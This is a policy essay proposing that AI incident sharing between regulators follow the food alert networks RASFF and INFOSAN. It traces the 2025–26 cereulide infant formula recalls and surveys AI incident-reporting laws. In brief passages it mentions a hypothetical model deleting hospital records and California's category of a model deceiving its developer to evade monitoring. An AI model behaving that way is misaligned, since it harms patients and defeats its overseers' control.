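# Food safety alert networks as a model for sharing AI incidents between national regulators

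## What the two food alert networks are, and what an AI version would share

A rapid alert network is a permanent system that national authorities use to warn one another of hazards that may have crossed a border. Food regulators have two. The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) links the European Union countries and four neighbours, and EU law requires its members to use it. The International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN) covers almost the whole world, and participation is voluntary. Two United Nations agencies, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), run INFOSAN together.

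Both networks exist because food is sold across borders, beyond the legal powers of any one country's inspectors. The most capable AI models are distributed even more widely. A company can offer a new model in a hundred countries on the day of its release, and the authority that first learns of a fault may not be the one able to correct it.

### RASFF, the binding network

RASFF began in 1979 with a "gentlemen's agreement" among the nine countries then in the European Community to set up an information system, a year after mercury turned up in oranges in Germany and the Netherlands, according to RASFF's historical timeline, *Making sure your food is safe since 1979*. Officials first warned one another by telephone, later by telex, fax and email, and now through an online platform, iRASFF.

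The law followed in stages. *Rapid Alert System for Food in the European Union* (Brunko, Dewèvre and colleagues, 2002), a history by officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts the start a year earlier, in 1978, with a decision on urgent threats to consumers from products in general. Another decision replaced that one in 1989, and a directive on product safety replaced both in 1992. The directive obliged a country to notify only when a dangerous product could reach the market outside its own territory. The officials observed that a single market made it increasingly hard to be sure a product would stay in one country, so it was useful to notify anyway.

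Since 2002, RASFF has been based on Article 50 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law (current text on EUR-Lex). Each member state names a contact point, the one office that sends and receives notifications for all of that country's authorities, as do the Commission and the European Food Safety Authority, which gives the EU scientific advice on food. A member that has any information about a serious risk to human health from food or animal feed must notify the Commission immediately, and the Commission must immediately pass the information to the rest of the network. Members must also notify the Commission when they take certain protective measures, such as forcing a recall or turning a cargo away at the EU's border because of a health risk. A member that receives a warning must tell the Commission what it did in response.

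The Commission is the hub that checks notifications and relays them. Countries outside the EU can join by agreement if they reciprocate and keep information equally confidential. BVL's *The European Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF)*, a guide from Germany's food safety authority, lists all the EU states and the four members of the European Free Trade Association (Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland), for a total of 31 countries.

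The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) includes a case that shows how RASFF works day to day. On 4 August 2025, Slovenian authorities sent a warning that lead, nickel and other metals were leaching out of decorated enamel mugs. The mugs came from China through a distributor in the United Kingdom, and shops and online retailers had sold them in 25 countries and Northern Ireland. Authorities across Europe withdrew, detained or destroyed stock. Later messages narrowed the warning because some variants, such as mugs with a white inner surface, met the safety rules. Slovenian authorities could not order shops in other countries to remove the mugs, but they could use RASFF to send their test result to the authorities who had that power.

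Koen Van Dyck, a Commission head of unit, told EASVO, a European association of state veterinary officers, that members sent 5,344 RASFF notifications in 2025, 2% more than the year before (*Annual report Alert and Cooperation Network ACN released*). Hungary's food safety office, Nébih, published a breakdown in *Riasztási és Együttműködési Hálózat*. Of the total, 1,460 were alert notifications, the most urgent kind, for a serious risk that is already on the market and needs rapid action. Another 1,428 reported goods refused at the border, and nearly all the rest were less urgent notices. Food accounted for 4,909 notifications, and most of the others concerned feed or materials that touch food, like the mugs.

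The 5,344 is easily confused with a larger number that often appears next to it, 10,490, which covers the whole Alert and Cooperation Network, a group of six networks that share the iRASFF platform. According to the platform's user guide, the European Commission's *iRASFF application*, the other five handle breaches of food rules without a health risk, suspected fraud, plant health, pets and animal welfare. The wider total grew by 11% in 2025, and much of that growth seems to have come from the animal welfare network, which opened in October 2024 and had 929 notifications in its first full year. Van Dyck took the increase as a sign of alertness. That may be right, but notifications can rise because there are more hazards or because people look harder for them, and the count alone doesn't show which happened. Notification counts from an AI network would be just as hard to interpret.

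### INFOSAN, the voluntary network

Outside Europe, food investigators long depended on personal contacts and specialist networks, which sometimes worked very well. *The utilisation of tools to facilitate cross-border communication*, a review of practice between 1995 and 2020, describes a 1995 outbreak of *Salmonella* Agona that infected people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. A newly founded international *Salmonella* surveillance network helped investigators find the source, and several countries then acted quickly. Cases like this are good evidence that exchange between countries can solve an outbreak, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because an outbreak whose national clusters nobody connects is unlikely to produce such a report.

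Governments asked for a more regular system. Guajardo (2024), writing for the network's Secretariat in *The role of the International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN)*, describes how it began. In 2000 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states take decisions, called for better communication about food safety. In 2002 it expressed serious concern about natural, accidental and intentional contamination, and asked WHO to help countries respond to such emergencies. INFOSAN opened in 2004.

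FAO's *International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN)* (2023) describes a voluntary global network with a joint FAO/WHO Secretariat as its hub. INFOSAN has no counterpart to Article 50. The Secretariat assesses reports and signals of events that may matter internationally, asks countries to verify them, and sends out alerts. By 2024 the network reached 189 of WHO's 194 member states. It had 857 registered members, up from 215 in 2013, because a country can register its health, agriculture, trade and fisheries authorities as well as its emergency contact point.

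According to Guajardo, INFOSAN's Secretariat intervened in only about 40 incidents a year from 2014 to 2017. The figure doubled to 84 in 2018, peaked at 248 in 2021 and then settled just under 200. *Number of incidents reported to global food safety network has increased sharply* (Whitworth, 2026) gives a total of 442 notifications for 2024 and 2025. That is about 221 a year, more than in 2023 but fewer than in 2021, so the headline overstates the change. RASFF supplied 273 of the 442, and all other sources supplied the remaining 169.

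At its 2025 pace, RASFF receives as many notifications in about fifteen days as INFOSAN does in a year. Legal duty probably explains some of the difference, but the two counts also measure different things. INFOSAN is for events of international significance, while RASFF also records single cargoes stopped at a port. RASFF's members also trade heavily with one another and have the laboratories to find problems. Counting only the most urgent RASFF notifications lowers the ratio to between six and seven to one, which is still large for a network with a sixth as many countries.

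The two networks are also linked. Guajardo noted that a 2019 Commission decision required the EU side to use INFOSAN when a hazard affects trade with countries outside the EU.

### The hazards an AI network would deal with

An AI version would need its own terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in 2023 but no longer is. A model's provider is the company that develops it and makes it available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Many providers keep their best models on computers they control and let customers use the models over the internet.

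With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download, copy and run the parameters, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. Once people have copies, the provider cannot get them back.

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes harm. For example, a hospital in Portugal might let a model tidy up its patient records, and the model might delete several hundred files that doctors need that week. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would be a near miss if the same model attempted the same deletion at a clinic in Chile, but the clinic's software blocked the command because the model lacked permission. The clinic would still learn as much about the model's fault as the hospital did.

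A border rejection is roughly the food-control equivalent of a near miss, since the hazard is found before anyone eats the food. RASFF members must report these rejections too.

### Reporting, sharing and publishing

Discussions of "incident reporting" often run together three activities that have different audiences and need different rules.

One is a firm's report to its regulator. A separate article of Regulation 178/2002 requires a food business to tell its national authority if it has reason to believe it has sold harmful food. In the imagined case, the provider would tell a regulator in its home state, the country whose authorities supervise it, that the model had deleted records in Portugal.

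Another is a warning from one regulator to others, which is what RASFF and INFOSAN are for. The home state's regulator, or the Portuguese one, would warn its counterparts in Chile and every other country where hospitals might be using the model, before the same thing happened there.

The last is a public incident database, which anyone can search. A well-known example is the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on press coverage. Food has the RASFF Window, which is easily confused with the alert network because they share a name. Only the authorities of member countries and the Commission have access to the network itself, according to European Sources Online's *Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF)*. The public can search summaries of the notifications, as Food Standards Scotland's *European Commission food alerts Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed RASFF* explains.

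A firm can include trade secrets in a report to a regulator that has legal power over it and a duty to keep them confidential. A warning to foreign authorities has to contain enough for them to act on, such as the exact product and where it went, and it may have to be sent before anyone has confirmed the cause. A database entry can be written once the facts are known, and it can leave out customers' names.

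One activity also does not automatically lead to another. A country could require every provider to report incidents, as some AI laws now do, without its neighbours ever learning of them, because the regulator that receives a report may lack the duty, channel or permission to pass it on. But an alert network can share only what at least one authority already knows. RASFF gets much of its information from inspections and laboratory tests as well as from firms. An AI regulator that cannot test models itself would depend far more on what providers choose or are required to tell it.

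### Food as a comparison

The question is which features of the food networks would work for incidents involving frontier models. These features include a legal duty to notify, a single contact point in each country, a central hub that checks and relays alerts, limits on who can see them, a way to trace the hazard, and a duty to report back.

There is some reason to think the design could work for AI. Food and other consumer goods had separate alert networks under the same EU directive in the 1990s, and the non-food network continues as Safety Gate, which covers products such as toys and cosmetics. It carried a record 4,671 alerts in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026). So the arrangement does not depend on anything specific to food. However, both networks have had the support of a single market and a common executive,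 and an AI network would have to include governments that share neither.

Countries in RASFF exchanged warnings, and the Commission sorted them, before they had fully agreed on what counted as dangerous. Brunko and colleagues reported in 2002, more than twenty years after the system began, that the EU had not fully harmonised its limits for contaminants and microbes, and that notifications often relied on national standards. This history weakens a common objection to any AI network, which is that regulators do not yet agree on what counts as dangerous.

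The same officials set two conditions for extending the network beyond Europe, and these would be harder to meet for AI. A single body must collect, analyse and redistribute the information. Each country must also be able to offer its partners information as good as what it receives, which requires systems for gathering and analysing data and for tracing products. Most governments have at least some capacity to test food, but very few can examine a frontier model. INFOSAN in effect waived the second condition and admitted nearly everyone, and its members still exchange little information through it. The founders of an AI network would have to choose at the outset between a small group of capable regulators who exchange a great deal and a nearly universal membership in which most countries mainly receive information.

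AI models also differ from food in ways that don't depend on who belongs to the network. Food comes in batches, and each batch stays somewhere until someone eats it or an official removes it. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off for every customer in the world at once, so a foreign regulator may have nothing to withdraw and may only need the provider's home state to act. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the provider can't remove their copies, even if it cooperates fully.

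Frontier models also come from a handful of companies in very few countries, whereas almost every country exports food. A food regulator that sends a warning can expect to need one from another country before long, so it has a reason to keep sending them. Most AI regulators would receive warnings but have few to offer, and the large providers' home countries, which would hold most of the information, would gain less from sharing it.

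Finally, an AI alert can itself enable harm, whereas a food alert is usually harmless. A notice about *Salmonella* in chocolate doesn't explain how to contaminate chocolate, but a notice that quotes the exact wording users entered to get round a model's safeguards gives readers a method they can use until the provider fixes the fault.

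## A food alert from detection to recall: the infant formula case of 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and April 2026, companies around the world recalled infant formula because it might contain cereulide, a toxin that some strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* produce. Both RASFF and INFOSAN handled the case. Nestlé, several governments and a campaign group have published dates for events in the case, so readers can trace the warning from a factory laboratory to regulators on other continents and see where it slowed down.

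Cereulide causes vomiting, usually within six hours. The symptoms normally pass within a day, though in rare cases a high dose damages organs, according to *Product recalls following the detection of cereulide in infant formula* (2026), an overview by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). Boiling does not destroy the toxin, so parents cannot make contaminated formula safe by preparing it carefully. Young babies are most at risk because vomiting dehydrates them quickly.

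### The December alert

Nestlé found the toxin at the end of November 2025 at its factory in Nunspeet, in the Netherlands, during routine checks after installing new equipment on a production line. Further results in early December confirmed traces in products still under the company's control, according to a Nestlé statement to *Le Monde* reported by NL Times (2026). Nestlé has acknowledged that it waited days for an analysis of the health risk before alerting any authority, according to Arab News' *Nestle acknowledges delay before baby milk recall* (2026).

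Accounts differ by a day on when Nestlé notified the Dutch authorities. The Dutch health ministry, Ministerie van VWS (2026), put the date at 9 December in a memo to its minister. Nestlé gives 10 December, and the European Commission wrote in its annual report that Nestlé "formally" notified the authorities that day. An informal message on the 9th would explain the difference.

Also on 10 December, Nestlé began to recall 25 batches, which it said it had sold in 16 European countries. The EU's disease control agency and its food safety authority counted 15 in their joint assessment, *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (ECDC and EFSA, 2026). The first French recall followed on 11 December. Whitworth (2025) reported that in Finland and Denmark, Nestlé said the reason was *Bacillus cereus* on part of the Nunspeet production line.

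The first RASFF notification came from Italy, one of the countries where Nestlé had sold the formula. ECDC and EFSA date it to 10 December. In *European response to massive baby milk contamination by cereulide toxin* (2026), a letter to the Commission, the consumer campaign group foodwatch dates it to 12 December, citing the entry in the RASFF Window, the public database. The earlier date has better support, because ECDC and EFSA consulted the RASFF contact points of all 31 countries and the Commission also dates the first entry to the 10th. Italy may have sent the notification that day and the public entry may have appeared two days later.

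Italy notified first, which is odd because the factory was in the Netherlands and Nestlé had told the Dutch food authority, the NVWA. In its letter, foodwatch asked why the NVWA had warned nobody. The Dutch health minister, Hermans, denied this in written answers to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dobbe (SP)* (2026), saying that the NVWA made one RASFF notification in early December and another in early January. Yet ECDC and EFSA list 13 notifications from eight countries, but none from the Netherlands. Both accounts can be right if the NVWA sent a follow-up notification under Italy's entry, meaning a later message that adds facts to an existing notification. The NVWA certainly used follow-ups in January and February.

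Hermans also said that the NVWA gave the Dutch public no warning in December because the suspect line had made formula only for export and, as far as the NVWA knew, no child in the Netherlands was drinking it. The state with the best information about the hazard therefore had little domestic reason to publicise it. An AI provider's home state would be in the same position if a fault affected only a version of a model offered abroad.

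### The January recall

At the time of the December alert, Nestlé and the NVWA mistakenly believed that the cause was one contaminated production line, so the recall covered only what that line had made. By 24 December Nestlé had traced the toxin to arachidonic acid (ARA) oil, which manufacturers add to formula for its nutritional value. Several Nestlé factories used the oil.

FoodNavigator-LATAM's *From regulatory gaps to litigation* sets out Nestlé's own chronology, in which the company blocked products containing the oil as soon as it made the link. It told the supplier on 29 December, after a laboratory confirmed the result, and told trade associations a day later to inform other manufacturers. It began notifying further food authorities on 2 January and launched a worldwide recall on 5 January. Hermans told parliament that the NVWA learned of the contaminated ingredient on 5 January.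 Two of the newly recalled products had been on sale in the Netherlands, and the NVWA published its first warning to Dutch parents the same day.

Government inspectors had meanwhile collected evidence that the problem went beyond Nunspeet. On 16 December Austrian inspectors took samples of German-made Nestlé formula from shops, and Austria reported cereulide in it through RASFF on 5 January, 20 days later. Croatian inspectors sampled a Nunspeet product, also on 16 December, and Croatia reported a positive result on 22 January, 37 days later. It is unclear how much of each delay was laboratory time. But an Austrian result before Christmas would have contradicted the production-line explanation without any help from Nestlé, which is a good argument for giving regulators the means to test products themselves.

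According to WHO's *International food safety event* (2026), the INFOSAN Secretariat began contacting affected countries on 7 January, after confirmation that the products had gone beyond the EU. Spain sent a new RASFF notification and Switzerland sent two on 8 January, and by 27 January all 13 notifications were in the system.

### How long each handover took

The table shows the delay at each handover. The only fixed time limits that applied were in RASFF's rules, which allow a member 48 hours to send an alert notification and the Commission 24 hours to relay it.

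| Handover | Dates | Delay | Fixed limit in the networks' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nestlé's first finding to the Dutch authority | End of November to 9 or 10 December | About 10 days | None |
| Dutch authority to RASFF | 9 December to 10 or 12 December | 1 to 3 days | 48 hours, then 24 hours for the relay |
| Nestlé's finding about the oil to further authorities | 24 December to 2 or 5 January | 9 to 12 days | None |
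| RASFF to INFOSAN | 10 or 12 December to 7 January | 26 to 28 days | None |

The last figure overstates INFOSAN's delay. The December recall covered only European countries, so the Secretariat had no reason to write to Brazil or Singapore about it. The handover came two days after the worldwide recall on 5 January.

The warning took about 38 days to get from Nunspeet to INFOSAN's first messages. For roughly the first ten days, the authorities were unaware of the toxin Nestlé knew about. For the next two weeks, everyone was working with the wrong cause. Nestlé then knew about the oil for nine to twelve days before it told most of the authorities concerned. The step covered by RASFF's deadline was the shortest, and full compliance would have saved at most two days. An AI network that copied only the deadlines between regulators would do little about a provider that investigated privately for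 ten days before reporting.

Nestlé had a legal duty to report harmful food that it had sold, but it is not obvious when that duty began in this case. According to the French agriculture ministry, the batch in which Nestlé found the toxin had not gone on sale, and the first recall covered other batches from the same factory. Nestlé could therefore argue that it needed the risk analysis to know whether it had sold anything dangerous.

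The EU also had no common limit for cereulide. The NVWA was using a safe intake from 2013 of 0.03 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, as Hermans explained in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Diederik van Dijk (SGP)* (2026). The assessment behind that figure had not considered infants, who are particularly sensitive, according to BfR. On 2 February EFSA recommended 0.014 micrograms for infants, less than half as much, and all the EU's food authorities adopted it. foodwatch's letter mentions a reading of 0.58 micrograms per kilogram, dated 1 December, in the Italian notification. BfR gives the 2013 threshold for food as 1.8 micrograms per kilogram and the new one for powdered infant formula as 0.43. If the reading was for powder, it was about a third of the old threshold but about a third above the new one. The change matters for assessing Nestlé's conduct, because a company could in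 good faith have judged the product safe in December and been wrong by the February standard.

This excuse is weaker for the second delay, because by 24 December Nestlé had already recalled formula over the toxin and knew that other factories had used the same oil.

The new limit also led to more recalls. According to the ministry's memo, Danone recalculated its risks and on 6 February began recalling about two million kilograms of product from 18 countries. The Nunspeet factory recalled batches that had passed its tests in December. La Télé's *Laits infantiles contaminés à la céréulide* (2026) reports that the EU's member states approved permanent limits for powdered and liquid formula on 6 November 2026. A French parliamentary report had called for such a rule in June, on the grounds that the lack of a specific criterion left gaps in inspections.

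### Tracing the oil to one supplier

*Analysis of cereulide incident reveals persistent challenges in infant formula* (Whitworth, 2026) names the oil's producer as the Chinese company Cabio Biotech. The oil reached formula makers by several routes, so the notifications at first looked like separate problems at separate factories. ECDC and EFSA reconstructed the routes from RASFF messages but did not name the companies.

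A Swiss producer mixed the oil into blends for Nestlé's factories in at least ten countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. A German supplier sold it to four other companies. One of these, in the Netherlands, made a blend that an Italian and a French manufacturer used. An Irish factory made contaminated base powder that plants in other countries turned into finished formula, so a German company's tin could contain the toxin because of an Irish ingredient. By mid-February, eight companies had found they had received the oil and had begun recalls.

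Each company could name its immediate supplier because EU food law requires it to keep that record. The authorities attached this information to the notifications as follow-ups. By 4 February, the 13 notifications had 464 follow-ups, including 278 on Italy's original one. The Commission also used the incident to try out TraceMap, its new software for connecting such records.

In the annual report's foreword, the Commission's food safety director, Sandra Gallina, credits this accumulation of notifications with leading companies and authorities to the common supplier. According to ECDC and EFSA, however, Nestlé's own investigation identified the oil, which prompted the other companies to investigate. The dates support this account, because Nestlé made the link by 24 December, when Italy's was still the only original notification among the 13. RASFF's contribution was to show how far the oil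 had spread, which Nestlé could not have done alone because it had no access to its competitors' purchasing records. The nearest equivalent in AI is a fault in a model that many companies have built into their products. The provider might find the cause, but only the regulators together could see every product it affected.

The records also made it possible to date the contamination. Tests on 65 batches of oil delivered since April 2023 showed that it began around October 2024 and was worst in July 2025. Manufacturers had therefore used contaminated oil for about 13 months before anyone noticed. RASFF could not have sent a warning in that period because no member had anything to report.

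Tracing stalled for lack of information from China. In January the Commission asked INFOSAN to find out from the Chinese authorities where the affected oil had gone, what had caused the contamination, and what the producer had done about it. The authorities had supplied none of this information by 13 February. A month later WHO still had neither an analysis of the cause nor complete records from the manufacturer, and it warned that further recalls were possible. According to the Commission's annual report, investigators believe the contamination happened during production of the oil, but China has not officially confirmed this.

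INFOSAN could pass on the Commission's questions but could not make anyone answer them, so the EU relied on its control over its own border. On 24 February the Commission adopted emergency rules that require laboratory tests and official certificates for ARA oil from China. The rules protect European infants from new shipments but do not reveal which other companies bought the earlier ones. An AI network could face the same problem if the large providers' home states take part only voluntarily, and its regulators could not hold a model at a port until it was certified.

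### Countries and cases

By 25 February, WHO had identified 99 countries and territories that had received contaminated formula, other nutritional products or oil blends. Many reports give figures of 60 to 70, which cover only Nestlé's recall.

WHO counted 144 suspected and confirmed cases in ten countries and territories between 1 January and 25 February. The United Kingdom had 61 and Spain 41. Laboratories confirmed only eight, all in Belgium. INFOSAN counted a case as suspected if the patient had symptoms and had consumed a recalled product, and as confirmed if a laboratory also found evidence in a sample from the patient.

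Countries did not all apply these definitions, and WHO's total depends heavily on which cases it includes. WHO left out 221 reports from the Netherlands and 32 from Denmark because parents had reported them directly. Adding them would bring the total to 397. WHO included 11 infants from France, although ECDC and EFSA had found that only five of them had definitely consumed recalled formula. WHO's list does not include Luxembourg, although one of the three infants that doctors examined there had drunk formula containing the toxin. Nor does it include Switzerland, although Swiss authorities had received 20 reports of suspected cases, according to Food Safety News' *Infant formula contamination dates back to 2024*.

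The true number could be well above or below 144. Most clinical laboratories cannot test for cereulide, and the symptoms resemble those of stomach viruses common in winter, so doctors will have missed some poisonings and parents will have blamed the formula for some illnesses caused by viruses. The figure is also not final. The British count rose from 44 to 61 in the last twelve days before WHO's cut-off, and companies kept announcing recalls until April.

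The evidence on deaths is also incomplete. ECDC and EFSA reported two unexplained infant deaths in France. Both babies had consumed recalled formula, but by mid-February investigators had found no link between it and the deaths. Later official and press accounts refer to three deaths under investigation.

### The dispute over the response

The Commission considers the case a success. Gallina concluded that "even when signals are weak, the system works". The annual report cites the coordinated recalls, EFSA's rapid work on a safe limit, and the import rules the Commission adopted 76 days after the first notification. It also notes that nobody has confirmed a severe health outcome.

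The evidence supports this reading for the period after RASFF had the facts. Authorities in dozens of countries knew which batches to look for, and after 2 February EU authorities applied the same limit. But the report goes too far in claiming that the measures prevented any further exposure as soon as the contamination came to light. Nestlé knew of the toxin in November, and formula from other factories stayed on sale into January. ECDC and EFSA describe four Austrian infants who fell ill between 26 January and 6 February, one of whom had drunk formula that tested positive.

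The case is also doubtful evidence that RASFF works on weak signals. A laboratory result from the manufacturer triggered the alert, and that is about as strong a signal as a food regulator can get. The weak signals were the illnesses among babies, and health authorities did not detect the contamination from them. Denmark told other EU countries about ill infants on 19 December, after the first recall. According to foodwatch, some parents had telephoned manufacturers as early as November and received no reply.

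The group argues that both the companies and the authorities warned people too late. Nestlé admitted that it waited for a risk analysis, which supports the charge against the company. The charge against the authorities also has some support, because the NVWA first warned Dutch parents four weeks after Nestlé first reported to it. The claim that the NVWA filed nothing with RASFF is less certain, because the minister denied it. The NVWA could hardly have warned parents in early December about Dutch products that nobody yet suspected.

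Nestlé also faced accusations of "quiet" recalls. *Nestlé hits back at fresh cereulide claims* (Best, 2026) says that public broadcasters in France, Belgium and Switzerland reported in May that the company had discreetly removed formula from sale in Austria and Germany from 24 December, almost two weeks before it told the public. Nestlé replied that it had acted with full transparency and had carried out no such recall. A withdrawal takes a product out of the supply chain, while a recall also gets it back from consumers. A withdrawal alone therefore leaves parents feeding their children from tins they already have. RASFF messages document one case at another company in which the public recall of three products came four days after Germany reported their withdrawal on 26 January.

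French prosecutors are examining whether any of this was criminal. On 30 January, the Paris prosecutor's office opened five investigations into formula from Nestlé, Lactalis, Danone, Babybio and La Marque en moins, after complaints from foodwatch and families (Parquet de Paris, 2026). The suspected offences include deceiving buyers in a way that endangers health, which carries up to seven years in prison, and failing to withdraw or recall a harmful product. Prosecutors in Angers, Bordeaux and Blois kept their own inquiries into whether formula had caused infants' deaths or illnesses. The Paris office announced no charges in its statement of 13 February. In July, *Contaminated baby formula* (Dupin, 2026) reported that the discreet recalls had also gone to the French courts.

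The NVWA is conducting its own inquiry with the Dutch dairy inspectorate, which covers, among other things, whether companies reported on time and in full. Hermans told parliament that the NVWA would publish combined results and that the minister could not release details about individual companies. The Netherlands may therefore not publish an official account of the longest delays in the case, which occurred inside Nestlé.

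## Which AI incident reports governments receive now

An AI alert network would depend on what companies tell governments and when, as the food networks did in the formula case. As of December 2026, the European Union and California require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents, and New York's law is due to take effect in January. China requires AI services to report unlawful content. A network could share the reports these laws produce, but neither the EU's rule for frontier models nor California's law requires the authority that receives a report to warn regulators in other countries.

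### Who must report what

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
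| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The harms listed in the Act, as above | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | No practical effect until December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Yes, since January 2026 |
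| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | California's definition | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| China, rules of 2023 | Providers of generative AI and "deep synthesis" services | Unlawful content and users' misuse | No fixed number of days | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models | No duty to report single incidents; results of safety work only | None for incidents | Science ministry | Yes, since January 2026 |
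| Japan, United Kingdom | No duty specific to AI incidents | | | | |

The EU AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which include frontier models. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU and US definitions of incidents. The EU definition depends on harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

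Article 55 does not set a deadline in days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code promise an initial report within two days if their model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must report even if they only have reasonable grounds to suspect that the model was the cause. But the code is voluntary, and providers may comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, so its only deadline was the Act's "without undue delay".

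The code's time limits start when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be some time after it learns of the incident. Suppose a provider hears on 1 March that a customer's system has seriously injured someone, and works out on 20 March that its own model played a part. Under the code, it would have until 4 April to report. Even a 15-day limit that started on 1 March would leave the provider considerable time to investigate privately, since Nestlé's delay of about ten days would have met it.

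California's SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's parameters or from loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the statute limits to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York adopted the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of its law would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

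A company may therefore have to report an event in one place but not in another. If thieves copied a model's parameters and nobody was hurt, a provider that had signed the EU code would have five days to report the theft, while California would not require a report. If a model hid its actions from its developer during ordinary use, California could require a report before anyone was harmed, but the EU's list of harms would not cover the event.

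Many ordinary failures would not have to be reported anywhere. EU law would require a report on the records deleted at the Portuguese hospital only if the loss seriously harmed a patient or counted as serious harm to property. California law would not require one. Neither would cover the near miss at the Chilean clinic, since the EU code calls for data on near misses only as background in a report on an actual serious incident.

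China's duties mainly concern content. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a review of company practice by a US campaign group, summarises them. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the content and any misuse by users. Separate rules on deep synthesis, China's legal term for technology that generates or alters media, require services to keep records and report to the internet regulator in a "timely" way. A Chinese regulator might therefore never hear about an incident that doesn't involve content, such as the deleted hospital records.

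South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The developers must send the results of their safety work to the science ministry, but the law sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. Japan and the United Kingdom have general rules, such as those on data breaches, that would cover some AI failures.

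### Whether providers can find the incidents

A duty to report matters only once the provider knows something has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harm also happens where the provider can't see it, such as inside another company's product.

The EU code partly deals with this. Signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report a problem to the provider or directly to the AI Office.

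In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had published for reporting serious incidents. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures, and the Commission could not enforce Article 55 until nine months later. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had contacts in the relevant government agencies and a protocol for reaching them within 24 hours.

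Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice. If it works well, a rival company could learn of a fault before any regulator does.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendments

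Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty for "high-risk AI systems", which are finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 73*), the provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider in the March example would therefore have to report by the 16th, before it had finished its investigation. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

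According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), this duty was due to take effect in August 2026. The amendments on EUR-Lex, in force since 27 July 2026, kept Article 73's start date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 73 appears to bind nobody until those rules apply.

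Reports may also be slow to arrive after that. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the changes, systems in the listed uses that are already on the market by December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if their providers substantially modify them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these two categories will report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

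The country that the AI Office must inform may not be the one where the harm occurred. Suppose a US company with a legal representative in Ireland sells a recruitment system built on its own model, and the system unlawfully rejects applicants in Portugal because of their ethnicity. The company would have reported to the Portuguese authority under the original rule, but under the amended rule it would report to the AI Office, which would have to inform Ireland. The new provision does not require the AI Office to inform Portugal or any other country where employers use the system, although the office would have to notify Portugal before withdrawing the system there.

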